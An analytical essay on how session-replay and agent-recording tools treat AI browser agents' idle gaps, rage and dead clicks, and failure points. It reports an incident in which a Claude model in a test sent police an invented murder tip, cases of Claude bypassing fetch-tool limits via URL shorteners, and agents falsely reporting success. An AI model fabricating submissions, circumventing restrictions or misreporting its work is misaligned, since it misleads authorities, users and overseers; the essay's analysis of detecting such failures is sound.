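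When replays are used to evaluate a product, a visitor's mistake matters mainly if it causes trouble that the visitor notices. Suppose someone books a hotel room for June instead of July and leaves happy without noticing. There is no rage click, error or U-turn, and the company records a successful sale. A designer would want to know if hundreds of people did this, but could reasonably ignore a single case.

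The support worker who hears from that guest in July has to decide instead whether to refund the booking, which means judging what one person did and what the page showed them at the time. The worker needs to know whether the calendar opened on June by itself, and whether the guest paused over the summary before clicking "Book". The answers may be in a few seconds without input, on a page where everything worked, in a session that no ranking would have put near the top. Support staff are among the main users of session replay, so this assumption already fails for some of the people who watch recordings of human visitors.

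## What does an agent's session look like to a replay tool?

In a replay log, an agent's session has far fewer input events than a person's and consists mostly of gaps. The best descriptions of these logs come from researchers who want to detect agents, because they study the same input events that replay tools record.

### Clicks without a path

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website where visitors could book a flight, shop, or post in a forum. Seven commercial and open-source agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did each task three times. The students' mice produced continuous streams of movement events, while the agents produced a single movement event at each click, immediately followed by the press and release of the mouse button. In a replay, the agent's cursor would stay still for a while and then appear at the location of the next click.

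When a person moves the mouse to a button, the browser reports the pointer's positions along the way. Most agents instead act through browser automation, software that lets a program control the browser. The model chooses a button or a pair of coordinates, and the automation software sends the click straight there, so there is no series of positions to record. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found this pattern in 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a widely used automation library. No stream of pointer movement preceded the clicks, and each click took less than two milliseconds.

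*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found that agents generally rely on the keyboard more than the mouse, but it measured more than 150 pixels of pointer travel for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in one scenario. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, because total distance doesn't show whether the pointer moved smoothly or jumped.

Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, studied the same kind of data in 2026. It trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on sequences of mouse events. Agents leave so few events that the model had to learn from short sequences. According to Akamai, an agent's pointer typically appears at one point, goes directly to another and clicks. There are often gaps of two to three seconds between mouse events, which Akamai attributes to the agent "thinking".

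The people Akamai's model mistook for agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave. Akamai considers these mistakes reasonable and expects that adding event-timing statistics would reduce them. A sparse, direct session in a replay may therefore belong to a person who knew where to click.

### Text and scrolling

The agents that Wang and colleagues tested entered text in several ways. ChatGPT Agent and the AI browsers Atlas and Comet pasted it. By default, Claude's browser extension filled each field directly and sent only a change event, the signal that a field has a new value. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but very quickly. At the measured speeds, a 100-character message would take Browser Use about a second and a half and Manus a little over five seconds. Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once and types the rest.

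An agent's text may appear in a single frame of the replay, while a person might take half a minute to type the same message. In a player that counts typing as activity, each of the person's keystrokes would restart the idle timer. So even if both spent the same time thinking, the agent's session would contain more idle time, because the agent spends so little time acting.

Agents also scroll in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the target element, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their DOM access. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in several short bursts, which would fit an agent that checks the screen after each one. Choudhary and colleagues found no mouse-wheel events in any of their agent sessions, since Playwright scrolls the page without generating them. A recorder that logs the page's scroll position would still record the jump.

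Scrolling doesn't reliably show what an agent has read. An agent that receives the whole DOM can read a returns policy at the bottom of a page while the replay shows only the top. The same recording of a person would be good evidence that they never saw the policy.

### Where the time goes

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two leading open-source agents on 39 desktop tasks. At each step, Agent S2 takes a screenshot and has a language model plan the next action. A smaller model finds the right place on the screen, the agent acts, and the language model checks the result. Planning and checking took 87% of the time on average, while clicking, typing and other actions took 1.6%. The second agent, GTA1, generates several plans at each step and has a model choose one. It spent 97% of its time planning and choosing, and 0.7% acting.

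In one task, Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with restricted access, or about 48 seconds a step. If actions took their usual share of that time, they lasted roughly 40 seconds in total.

Agents have become much faster since then. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 combinations of model, settings and software on 50 desktop tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, averaged 89.5 seconds per task. The model and its supporting software took 75.7 seconds of this (85%). Carrying out actions and returning screenshots took 12.7 seconds, and waits that the agent requested took the remaining 1.1.

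Astra often sent several actions together, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter. It averaged 19 actions per task, in about six batches. A recorder would therefore log about six short bursts of input, with long gaps between them.

The table gives a rough gap length for six of the combinations, calculated by dividing the time per task by the number of batches. GPT-5.6 Luna appears twice because Aggarwal and colleagues ran it both directly and through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

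| Model and reasoning setting | Seconds per task | Batches per task | Seconds per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 85.9 | 14.0 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low, run directly | 73.6 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 127.1 | 16.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 89.5 | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low, run through Codex | 144.8 | 7.2 | 20.1 |
| Kimi K3, maximum, batched | 443.7 | 11.7 | 37.9 |

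These averages include the time before the first action and after the last, so the gaps between inputs are probably a little shorter. The difference is unlikely to move any of the six averages across rrweb's ten-second threshold. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra took almost the same time per task, but the player would usually treat Claude's gaps as active and Astra's as idle. Luna's gaps could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the software that ran it.

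The gaps can also grow during a run. Abhyankar and colleagues found that later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model a history of all previous steps each time. An agent that began with six-second gaps might end with 18-second ones, and the player would start skipping partway through even if the agent was doing the same kind of work. Current agents also have longer gaps on longer tasks. On a harder set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.5 seconds per batch and GPT-6 Astra averaged 21, though this may be due to harder decisions as well as longer histories.

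Both of these studies used desktop software, and agents may work faster on websites. The gaps of two to three seconds that Akamai describes would be too short to skip. But timing on websites also depends on the model. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models do tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon using the same control software, and trained a program to identify the model from its actions. The most useful clues were how much the gaps between actions varied, the average time between clicks, and the time before the first action.

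### Two runs of 40 steps

Suppose two agents book the same train ticket in the same 40 steps, with one input per step. The first acts every 6 seconds and the second every 14. Each run has 39 gaps between inputs. The table uses a ten-second threshold and the formula assumed earlier for rrweb's player, under which any skipped gap plays in about five seconds. The table ignores the time the inputs themselves take.

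| | Six-second gaps | 14-second gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the run | 3 min 54 s | 9 min 6 s |
| Gaps the player skips | None | All 39 |
| Time to watch with skipping on | 3 min 54 s | 3 min 15 s |

The player shows the entire first run at normal speed but treats the second as idle except at the moments of input, so the slower run takes less time to watch. The agents clicked the same buttons and saw the same pages, so the runs play back differently only because the models responded at different speeds.

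This could also affect whether anyone sees the session. If a product measured activity by adding up the time outside skipped gaps, the first run would have nearly four minutes of activity and the second almost none. PostHog's automatic scan leaves out recordings with less than ten seconds of activity, so it would leave out the second run if it measured activity this way.

Changing the threshold wouldn't help much. At five seconds, the player would skip every gap in both runs, and at 20 seconds it would skip none. A long gap is at least weak evidence that a human visitor has stopped using the page, but an agent produces a gap after every step, including the most important one.

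#### The response falls in the gap

The page's response to each action also falls in the gap between inputs. After the agent clicks, the page changes, the agent's software captures the new page, and the model generates the next action, all before the next input. A player that looks ahead is therefore already playing fast when the response appears.

A person also has to wait for the page, but often moves the mouse while waiting. If the player counts mouse movement as activity, this usually keeps playback at normal speed while the response appears. The customer with the declined payment was an exception, having reached for a phone instead. An agent's pointer stays still after every click, so playback can speed up during the response at every step of its session, rather than at just one point as in that customer's visit.

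How much the viewer misses depends on the player and the length of the gap. With 14-second gaps, the assumed rrweb formula gives a speed of 2.8 times normal. A message originally shown for three seconds would stay on screen for about one, which is enough to read a few words. At Kimi K3's average gap of 38 seconds, the speed would be 7.6 times normal and the message would last 0.4 seconds. A player that jumps straight to the next input would not show the message at all.

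Search results or a new page would still be on screen at the next click, so the viewer would see them at either speed. Skipping mainly hides temporary content, such as a warning that fades or a loading symbol that disappears. It is therefore less harmful than the number of skipped gaps suggests, but a temporary message may be the only visible reason for the agent's next action.

### Deciding, waiting and working elsewhere

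An agent may stop sending input while its model generates the next action, while it waits for the page, or while it works outside the browser. An inactivity rule based only on input treats all three pauses the same way.

In the studies above, agents spend most of their time deciding. If the page doesn't change during that time, skipping it loses nothing visible. A single gap can cover several decisions, since a model sometimes responds without acting. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash Preview at its low setting averaged 56 responses per task but sent only about 40 batches of actions. A viewer who sees a long gap can't tell whether the model made one slow decision or several quick ones.

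Skipping the time spent waiting for the page is riskier, because the page is most likely to change then. In Aggarwal and colleagues' standard set-up, the software waited two seconds after a batch of actions before returning a screenshot. They also tried a faster system that returned one within milliseconds. This cut the time spent carrying out actions and returning screenshots from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but GPT-6 Astra then took 99 seconds per task instead of 89.5. Some screenshots arrived before the program had responded. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, but the screenshot it received didn't show the window. A second screenshot, which the agent requested 5.8 seconds later, did.

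If this happened on a website, the replay would show the window opening promptly and the agent doing nothing for several seconds. A viewer might conclude that the agent had failed to understand the window, when it hadn't yet received an image of it. A DOM log doesn't record when the agent captured images of the page.

A website's recorder doesn't capture work an agent does outside the browser. Agent S2 begins each task by searching its records of similar tasks and, if it has a search engine, the web. These searches took only about 3% of its time, but other work outside the browser can take much longer. The desktop tasks in these studies involve office programs, email and code editors as well as Chrome. If an agent reads a hotel's prices and then spends 90 seconds entering them in a spreadsheet, the recording of the hotel's site will have a 90-second gap.

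A replay tool can partly distinguish when an agent is waiting from when it is deciding or working elsewhere. If a network request is still open or the page is still changing, the agent may be waiting for it, and a player could keep to a readable speed, much as Recast does for network waits. This would sometimes be wrong, because an image carousel can keep changing while the model decides what to do next. Deciding and working elsewhere can both leave an empty gap in the recording, and only the agent's own record of its steps can distinguish them.

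### When a person and an agent share a visit

Snowplow's *Agentic Browsing Breaks Sessions* describes visits split between a person and an agent. For example, someone arrives on a travel site, asks an agent to book a flight, and returns when the task is complete. While booking, the agent ignores the advertisements and the route the site's designers planned. Snowplow, which sells software for tracking online behaviour, says that such visits make ordinary engagement measures collapse.

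Whether a replay tool records one session or two depends partly on where the agent runs. Claude's extension and the Atlas browser run on the person's computer, so if the agent continues in the same browser, the recorder will probably treat everything as one visit. ChatGPT Agent and Manus run on remote computers and would normally appear as separate visitors. The person's session would contain a long gap or end early, and any purchase the agent made would appear in a session that seemed to come from someone else.

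When a person and an agent share a session, the same idle threshold applies to both. If the person compares flights for two minutes while moving the mouse, the player shows all of it at normal speed. If the agent then makes the booking over five minutes with 14-second gaps, the player shows that part in under two minutes, although a complaint is more likely to concern the booking than the browsing.

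The person can also unintentionally change how the agent's part plays. If they move the mouse every few seconds while watching, a player that counts pointer movement as activity will detect no idle time, but it may skip every gap if they walk away. The agent may also stop and ask the person to enter a password or approve a payment, and the length of that pause depends on the person rather than the model.

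To find where control passes between the person and the agent, Snowplow suggests checking for human activity, such as mouse movement, scrolling and taps, and looking at the speed and timing of page views. This should work best when the person and the agent take clear turns. It is harder when the person moves the mouse while the agent clicks, because the log mixes human movement with automated clicks. Short stretches also seem difficult, since Akamai misjudged people who clicked one link and left.

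A support worker dealing with a hotel room booked for the wrong month therefore also has to work out whether the guest or an agent chose June. On a desktop computer, a click with no pointer movement before it would hint at an agent, but on a phone a person's taps have no pointer path either.

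## Do frustration and error markers appear when an agent goes wrong?

An agent may click a broken button repeatedly, as a person would, but only as fast as its loop allows. If it clicks "Submit" five times, eight seconds apart, and nothing on the page changes, none of the eight rage-click rules with published numbers would mark this. Sentry's rule has the longest time limit, but it requires three clicks within seven seconds, an average gap of 3.5 seconds or less. The fastest of the six combinations in the timing tests described earlier averaged 6.1 seconds per batch of actions. However, the gaps of two to three seconds that Akamai describes would be short enough, so a fast agent could occasionally set off Sentry's rule.

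Mixpanel, Sprig and Sentry could still each record all five clicks as dead clicks, because their timers run out before the agent clicks again. Sentry misses people who leave the page before its seven-second timer ends, but a slow agent is still there. In Datadog, an agent that uses the keyboard instead of the mouse would leave no frustration signal.

Error clicks depend on the page's code, so they work for agents much as they do for people. If a click on "Place order" makes a script crash a second later, Amplitude's rule applies whether a person or an agent clicked. Thrashed cursors don't work for most agents, because their pointers jump from target to target, and a badly confused agent leaves the same few pointer positions as a competent one.

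Whether Hotjar marks a U-turn depends on the agent's speed. Hotjar counts a U-turn when the user goes back to the previous page within seven seconds, so it would mark an agent that opens the wrong page and returns after six seconds, but not one that takes 14 seconds to make the same correction.

Agents can also trigger rage-click rules when nothing is wrong. An agent that sends its actions in batches could click a calendar's "Next" button four times almost at once, which would count as a rage click under the rules of Datadog, Mixpanel and Sprig. So an agent is most likely to produce a rage click when it is confident enough to plan several clicks ahead.

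### Quantum Metric's silent failures

Quantum Metric, which sells session replay and analytics software, argues in *The agent that abandoned your site will never tell you why* (August 2026) that failing agents leave almost no traditional signals. Its examples are an agent that can't operate a store picker, can't get past a login wall, or needs a button that appears only after a script runs. The agent gives up and tells the customer it couldn't finish. It leaves no rage clicks, survey answers or support calls, and the session looks clean and methodical.

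Quantum Metric gives no measurements of agents' sessions. It cites its own research that customers referred by AI are twice as likely to abandon a site after an error, but those customers are people who followed a link from an AI system, so the figure is weak evidence about agents. The company also sells a remedy for the problem it describes, an AI system that can monitor agent traffic continuously.

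Its claim about rage clicks fits the published rules. The wider claim is too strong, because a store picker that doesn't respond could produce dead clicks, and a script that crashes could produce an error. The login wall is a better example of a silent failure, because the page works as designed and the agent reads it and leaves.

Quantum Metric advises separating agents from people and comparing where each group drops out. This could reveal a login wall that stops most agents, even if no individual session contains a marker. However, it works only for agents that stop before the end, because the site still records a sale when an agent buys the wrong item.

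### Finding the step that lost the task

Checking whether markers appear at the important moments requires first locating those moments, which researchers define differently. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if correcting it and adjusting the later steps to match would turn a failure into a success. When a run has several decisive errors, they choose the earliest.

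*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) looks for the first fatal step, after which the agent can no longer complete the task. If an agent has *T* steps in total, let ν<sub>t</sub> be 1 if some series of actions could still succeed in the *T* − *t* steps left after step *t*, and 0 otherwise. The first fatal step is then

`t* = min{t ≥ 1 : ν_t = 0}`

If the task was possible at the start and the website responds predictably, every failed run has exactly one step at which the task becomes impossible, because it cannot become possible again.

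Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room for July. It picks June at step 6, fills in the guest's details at steps 7 to 11, and clicks "Book" at step 12 on a rate that doesn't allow changes. Step 6 is the earliest decisive error, but step 12 is the first fatal step, because until then the agent could have gone back and corrected the month. On a replay timeline, both would appear as ordinary clicks on controls that worked.

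Finding these steps in real runs takes a lot of work. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents answer questions together, often by searching the web. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. By comparison, PostHog's median viewing session lasted 17 seconds. The experts also had the agents' full conversation, which a website's recorder doesn't capture.

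The researchers then asked language models to find the same steps. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the exact step only 14.2%. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

### What the first mistakes were

*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful counts. It examines 204 failed runs on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks in programs such as Chrome, email and spreadsheets. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 144 of the runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 produced 30 each. Annotators worked backwards from the final failure to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake. Two people labelled each run and chose the same step 85.8% of the time before discussing it. Both could see a machine's suggestion, which may have raised their agreement.

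In one run, the agent had to add up monthly sales in a spreadsheet and draw a line chart. At step 21 it treated the "Points and Lines" style as selected, although the screen showed "Points Only", and continued through the remaining dialogs. The program did what the agent asked and drew a chart with no lines.

The table groups the researchers' counts. The last column is an inference about how similar mistakes would appear in a website's replay, because OSWorld has no rage-click or dead-click detectors.

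| First mistake | Runs | Would a marker be likely? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread, missed or misunderstood something on the screen | 36 | No |
| Acted on the wrong target, or used the wrong kind of click, drag or typing | 25 | Sometimes, if the target doesn't respond |
| Wasted steps or repeated actions of little value | 21 | Often, as dead clicks or repeated page visits |
| Misjudged whether the task was finished | 18 | Only if the agent carried on too long |
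| Made another error of planning or reasoning | 71 | No |
| Attempted a task that was impossible by design | 20 | Sometimes, if the agent kept trying |
| Met a system problem or a resource limit | 3 | Sometimes |
| Failed because of a fault in the test itself | 10 | No |

If every wrong target, wasted step and system problem produced a marker, the first mistake would be marked in 49 of the 204 runs, or 24%. The true share could be lower, because a click on the wrong target often lands on another control that works. But a run that begins with a misreading may later hit errors or loops, so more than 24% of the runs might contain a marker somewhere.

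None of the 204 failures began with a hidden or disabled control, a badly drawn page or a slow response, which are the kinds of fault that Quantum Metric's examples involve and that the old markers detect best. The counts show that agents often fail when the software is working. They don't refute Quantum Metric, because OSWorld mostly uses established desktop programs in a controlled setting and only 28 of the failures were in Chrome. Live websites have more broken buttons and login walls.

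A marker on the first mistake wouldn't necessarily explain the failure either. The researchers restarted Claude's failed runs one step before the labelled mistake. The agent completed 13.9% of the tasks when given only a history of its actions, and 31.9% when given a human's diagnosis of the mistake.

### Mistakes that the website accepts

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), Chung, Byun and colleagues built ten working websites that record what each action means, such as opening a product page or sending a reply. They gave six agents 1,800 tasks, and success rates ranged from 34% to 85%. To locate where a failed run went wrong, they compared it with a successful run of the same task and found the last state the two shared.

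In many cases, the runs then took different routes before either had tried to finish. The failing agent's next action was most often to open an item's page (33% to 79% of these cases, depending on the agent), usually the wrong one. In a replay, opening the wrong product's page looks the same as opening the right one, and Hotjar would draw a page-visit icon for both.

Other agents finished too early. Many tasks included decoys that matched the target in everything a list of results showed, such as title, price and category, but had a different seller or delivery policy. An agent could tell them apart only by opening each item's page. Agents that finished too early had most often skipped this kind of checking, which markers can't show because they record only events that happened.

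U-turn markers could therefore mislead a viewer. A careful agent that opens an item, sees the wrong seller and goes back gets a U-turn marker each time it does so quickly enough, while a careless agent that adds the first match to the basket gets none. A product that ranked the two sessions by frustration signals would put the careful agent's session first.

Even when the agents in these tests found the right item, they failed to complete the task in 6% to 26% of cases. In one task, an agent had to react to a colleague's message with a fire emoji. It found the right conversation but chose a different emoji, which the site accepted.

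Agents also make many mistakes on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), people judged agents' attempts at tasks on real sites and found that most agents completed only about 30%. Their weaknesses included trouble with numbers and dates, too little exploration, and heavy reliance on keyword searches. The best score on the same tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3%. Current agents are much more capable, but a booking form will still accept a wrong date if that date is available.

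*EgoUseBench* (2026) similarly separates invalid actions and execution errors from cases where the agent chooses something on the page that conflicts with the request. An invalid action might produce an error marker. To recognize a conflicting choice, the viewer needs to know the request, which a website's replay doesn't include.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real, unsolved murder. The website accepted it, and nobody noticed for more than two months.

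The model was taking part in an automated test in which it had to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information about open cases. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open an account, buy anything, give personal data or make a destructive submission. But its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", the company said in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

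The model filled in the tip form at about 11:30 at night, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It also asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant.

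The notification email went to spam. Novaknown reports that Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never been forwarded for investigation. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

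Two days later, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it has found minimal. It doesn't name the organisations involved, so the name of the website comes from the police and the press. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

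#### How the tip might look in a replay

None of these accounts mentions a session recorder on the police website, so what follows is inference. If Hotjar had recorded the visit, the timeline would probably show a page visit, some text entry and a click on the submit button. If the site then displayed a thank-you message, the click wouldn't count as a dead click. One click is too few for a rage click, and a working form gives no reason to expect a JavaScript error. A visit from a witness with real information would produce almost the same icons.

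Rankings would probably not help. Hotjar's relevance score counts typing and form use, which might raise the session's rank a little, but a short visit with few actions would tend to rank low. PostHog's automatic scan would skip the session if it contained less than ten seconds of activity, which is quite possible for an agent that enters text all at once.

A viewer who opened the recording might still have noticed that the tip refers to a description the page doesn't contain. They would have to read the message and compare it with the page, though, and a website that collects tips about murders might well mask what people type. Even if they noticed the contradiction, it would show only that the tip was unreliable. To establish that the witness didn't exist, someone would need to know that a model wrote the message during a test. Anthropic's logs contained that information, and the mistake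 still went unnoticed for ten weeks.

An ordinary visitor could have done everything the agent did on the page. Anthropic describes most of the incidents in its report as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction when it should stop. This often starts with an obstacle that a recorder might log, such as a refused request, but in the published accounts of the tip, nothing blocked the model.

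Some of the other incidents might leave no session recording. In one category, Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A tool that only downloads a page's text doesn't normally run the page's scripts, so a replay recorder wouldn't start.

#### Judging harm automatically

A language model could read whole sessions and look for harmful actions, but early tests of this went badly. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic judges with human reviewers on recordings of web agents. The judges had to decide whether each run succeeded, whether it had unintended side effects, and whether the agent repeated itself. The table gives the results for two models in one of the tested set-ups. Precision is the share of a judge's positive answers that were right, and recall is the share of real cases it found.

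| Judgement | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, precision | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recall | GPT-4o, precision | GPT-4o, recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The run succeeded | 68.8% | 81.6% | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| The run had side effects | 14.0% | 34.7% | 7.7% | 91.7% |
| The agent repeated itself | 82.8% | 94.9% | 80.4% | 96.9% |

GPT-4o found nearly all the side effects, but only about one in 13 of its warnings was right. Claude raised fewer false alarms for each real case but missed about two-thirds of the side effects. Both models are nearly two years behind current ones, so the exact figures are out of date. The gap between the results for side effects and repetition is still informative, because repetition is visible in the sequence of actions, while whether a side effect is harmful depends on what the user wanted and what happens outside the browser.

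### When the agent reports success anyway

An agent can fail and then tell its user that it has finished. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues traced 18 of the 204 failures they studied to a wrong judgement about whether the task was complete, which includes both stopping too early and failing to stop. In one case study, the agent reported success while unfinished work was still visible on the screen. In another seven runs, the agent's first mistake was misreading the result of an action.

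A website's session replay does not capture an agent's false report to its user, because the report appears in a separate chat window or app. If a bank declines a payment and the agent tells the customer that the order went through, the shop's replay may contain the refusal but not the agent's message. The shop sees what looks like an abandoned purchase, and the customer may not complain until the delivery fails to arrive.

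A marker could still help if the developers had set the site to send a custom event for each completed order. The customer's support worker could then see that the event was missing. But the worker would have to compare the replay with what the agent said, because neither record is enough alone.

Like the agent itself, an outside judge can mistake a failed run for a success. In *AgentRewardBench*, about three in ten of the runs that GPT-4o and Claude accepted as successes had failed. The fixed checks supplied with the tasks were right 83.8% of the time when they reported a success, but they recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. A company that used a language model to filter out successful runs before anyone watched the rest would therefore also hide some failures that reviewers need to see.

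### Failures that ordinary markers would reveal

The strongest argument for keeping the old markers is that they can show when an agent is stuck in a loop. An agent that keeps clicking an unresponsive control should produce a series of dead clicks. One that moves back and forth between two pages produces a repeating row of page-visit icons, which a viewer can recognise without opening the replay. The results in *AgentRewardBench* suggest that software can recognise repetition too.

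Chung and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the agent carries on past the point where a successful run would have finished. OpenAI's agent mostly spent the extra steps opening more items (64%) and searching again (32%). For two smaller agents, Fara and GUI-Owl, 48% of the extra steps were navigation, such as going back or moving to another page of results. On a timeline, these runs would end with a long series of page visits and searches. A thorough shopper could produce the same pattern, so it is more useful when the viewer knows that an agent had a specific task.

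Markers are also useful when the website is at fault. Suppose a shop releases a new store picker that responds to touch and dragging but not to the simple clicks that agents send. Many agents would click it, get no response and leave. The dead clicks would all be on that element, and a developer could compare visits from before and after the release. Agents running the same model may also fail in the same way more consistently than people would, which would make the fault easier to find by counting dead clicks.

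But a marker may appear several steps after the original mistake. *TrajAudit* (2026) found that when an early plan was flawed, an automatic system for diagnosing failures in coding agents often chose a later step, where the flaw first became visible. A cluster of dead clicks could mislead a person in the same way. For example, an agent might open the wrong account page at step 4, then reach a greyed-out button at step 15 and click it repeatedly.

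*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* shows that when an agent gets stuck in a loop, the failure point depends on how it is defined. Suppose an agent has a limit of 50 steps and enters a harmless loop at step 15 that it never leaves, with ten steps still needed to finish the task. Under the strict definition, the fatal step is step 41, because only nine steps remain after it, but nothing unusual happens on the page then. The paper also considers placing the failure at the start of the loop, step 15. A row of dead clicks or repeated page visits would lead a viewer much closer to this point, and the cause is probably in the few steps before it.

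## How do recorders built for agents treat idle time and markers?

A website's recorder captures only what happens on that website. A company that runs agents can record inside the browser the agent controls and also keep the agent's log of its steps. Some services rent out cloud browsers for agents and record them, while others trace what the agent's software does. None of the five services compared below documents a feature that skips idle time, and only Laminar documents a replay synchronized with the calls to the model.

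### Why Browserbase gave up DOM replay

Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents, originally used rrweb for its replays because a DOM log is cheaper to store than video and needs no encoding. It switched to recording the screen on 15 January 2026, according to its *Session Recordings* (2026).

Browserbase describes the old replays as the weakest part of its product. Nested frames, canvas drawings and video players often broke them, and sometimes large sections of a page were missing. Other replays looked right but showed the wrong content. For example, a replay opened days later could show that day's weather instead of the weather during the session. A DOM log can have this problem when it stores the address of an image or frame rather than its contents, because the player then loads whatever is at that address now. A developer using such a replay to find out why an agent made a choice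 could easily misidentify the cause.

The new system records a screencast in four steps:

1. When the visible page changes, Chrome sends a screenshot through its developer tools connection, with a timestamp accurate to a fraction of a second.
2. The browser immediately passes the image on to storage without compressing it into video, which would take processing power away from the agent's work.
3. After every ten seconds of the session, the browser sends a message, and another machine turns that stretch into a short piece of video.
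4. Many machines can do this at once, so a six-hour session takes about as long to prepare as a six-minute one.

Browserbase's customers replay only about 8% of sessions, so the system can prepare the first 30 seconds and leave the rest until someone watches. That is still nearly fifty times the share of web recordings that PostHog's customers open. One likely reason is that Browserbase's customers are debugging software they run themselves, so they know when a run has failed and want to find out why.

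Viewers of a Browserbase replay can drag along a timeline, play at half, normal, double or four times normal speed, and switch between up to ten tabs without losing their place. Network and console panels stay synchronised with the video, according to Browserbase's *Introducing the Session Replay API*. There is also a list of events, such as page loads and network requests. If the agent uses Stagehand, Browserbase's automation software, a separate tab shows how long each operation took, how much text the model processed and what the operation returned.

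### Screen changes and missing input

Browserbase's recorder stores a new image only when the screen changes. This saves storage, but it doesn't save the viewer's time as inactivity skipping does. If a page stays still for 48 seconds while the model generates its next action, the video shows the same image for 48 seconds, and the viewer has to raise the speed or drag past it.

Playing the whole recording at a constant, faster speed works fairly well for agents. At four times normal speed, the two 40-step runs described earlier would take 59 seconds and 2 minutes 17 seconds to watch, compared with 3 minutes 54 seconds and 3 minutes 15 seconds under the assumed rrweb rule. The speedup doesn't depend on whether the agent's pauses exceed a threshold. But a message that stayed up for three seconds would be visible for only three-quarters of a second.

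A player could also skip only the periods when the screen doesn't change, although Browserbase doesn't document such a feature. In the declined payment, such a player would show the spinning wheel and the refusal at normal speed, then skip the last four minutes and ten seconds, when the payment form stayed the same.

This rule would work badly on other pages. An advert that changes once a second, like the image carousel described earlier, would leave no still stretch to skip. Browserbase says it captures a frame when the screen "meaningfully changes", but doesn't define that phrase. An agent can also make its most important decision while the screen is still. If it spends 20 seconds comparing two hotel rooms and chooses the wrong one, the screen doesn't change until it acts.

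A screencast also misses anything outside the visible part of the page. An agent that receives the whole DOM may respond to a notice further down, which a DOM log would contain. The video shows what the browser displayed. An agent that works from screenshots receives only some of those images, and one that works from the DOM may receive none, so Browserbase's claim that viewers can see the exact frames the agent saw is too strong.

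### Four other recorders

Kernel, another company that hosts browsers, also chose video over rrweb. Its *Introducing Browser Session Replays for Web Agents* argues that DOM replay can miss important transitions. Developers start and stop each recording themselves and can set a rate of 1 to 20 frames a second, according to *Start a browser session replay recording*. At ten frames a second, a 14-second decision takes up 140 almost identical frames. Kernel's browsers can normally shut down when idle, but the video software couldn't handle these interruptions, so a browser has to keep running while recording.

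Kernel documents only one way to leave out idle time, which is to stop the recording. It suggests doing this before someone enters personal data, for example. As with Grafana's automatic pause, nobody can recover the missing stretch later. The developer also has to decide what to leave out before knowing whether anything will go wrong.

The web infrastructure company Cloudflare uses rrweb to record sessions in its agent browsers. *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* (2026) announced the feature on 15 April. According to Cloudflare's *Session recording*, the recorder has rrweb's usual gaps and masks all form fields by default. Masking protects private data but prevents viewers from checking what date or message the agent typed. Customers can load the recordings into rrweb's own player, where turning on inactivity skipping applies the ten-second threshold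 that affects fast and slow agents so differently.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, records DOM changes, actions, console messages and network requests. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes two panels, one listing the pages the agent visited and the other its actions. Clicking an entry in either moves the replay to that moment. A sample viewer also marks clicks, completed form fields and page visits on the timeline, but doesn't try to detect frustration. Because an agent acts at every step, a 40-step run could have 40 markers, and a mistaken click, such as one on the wrong month, would look like any other.

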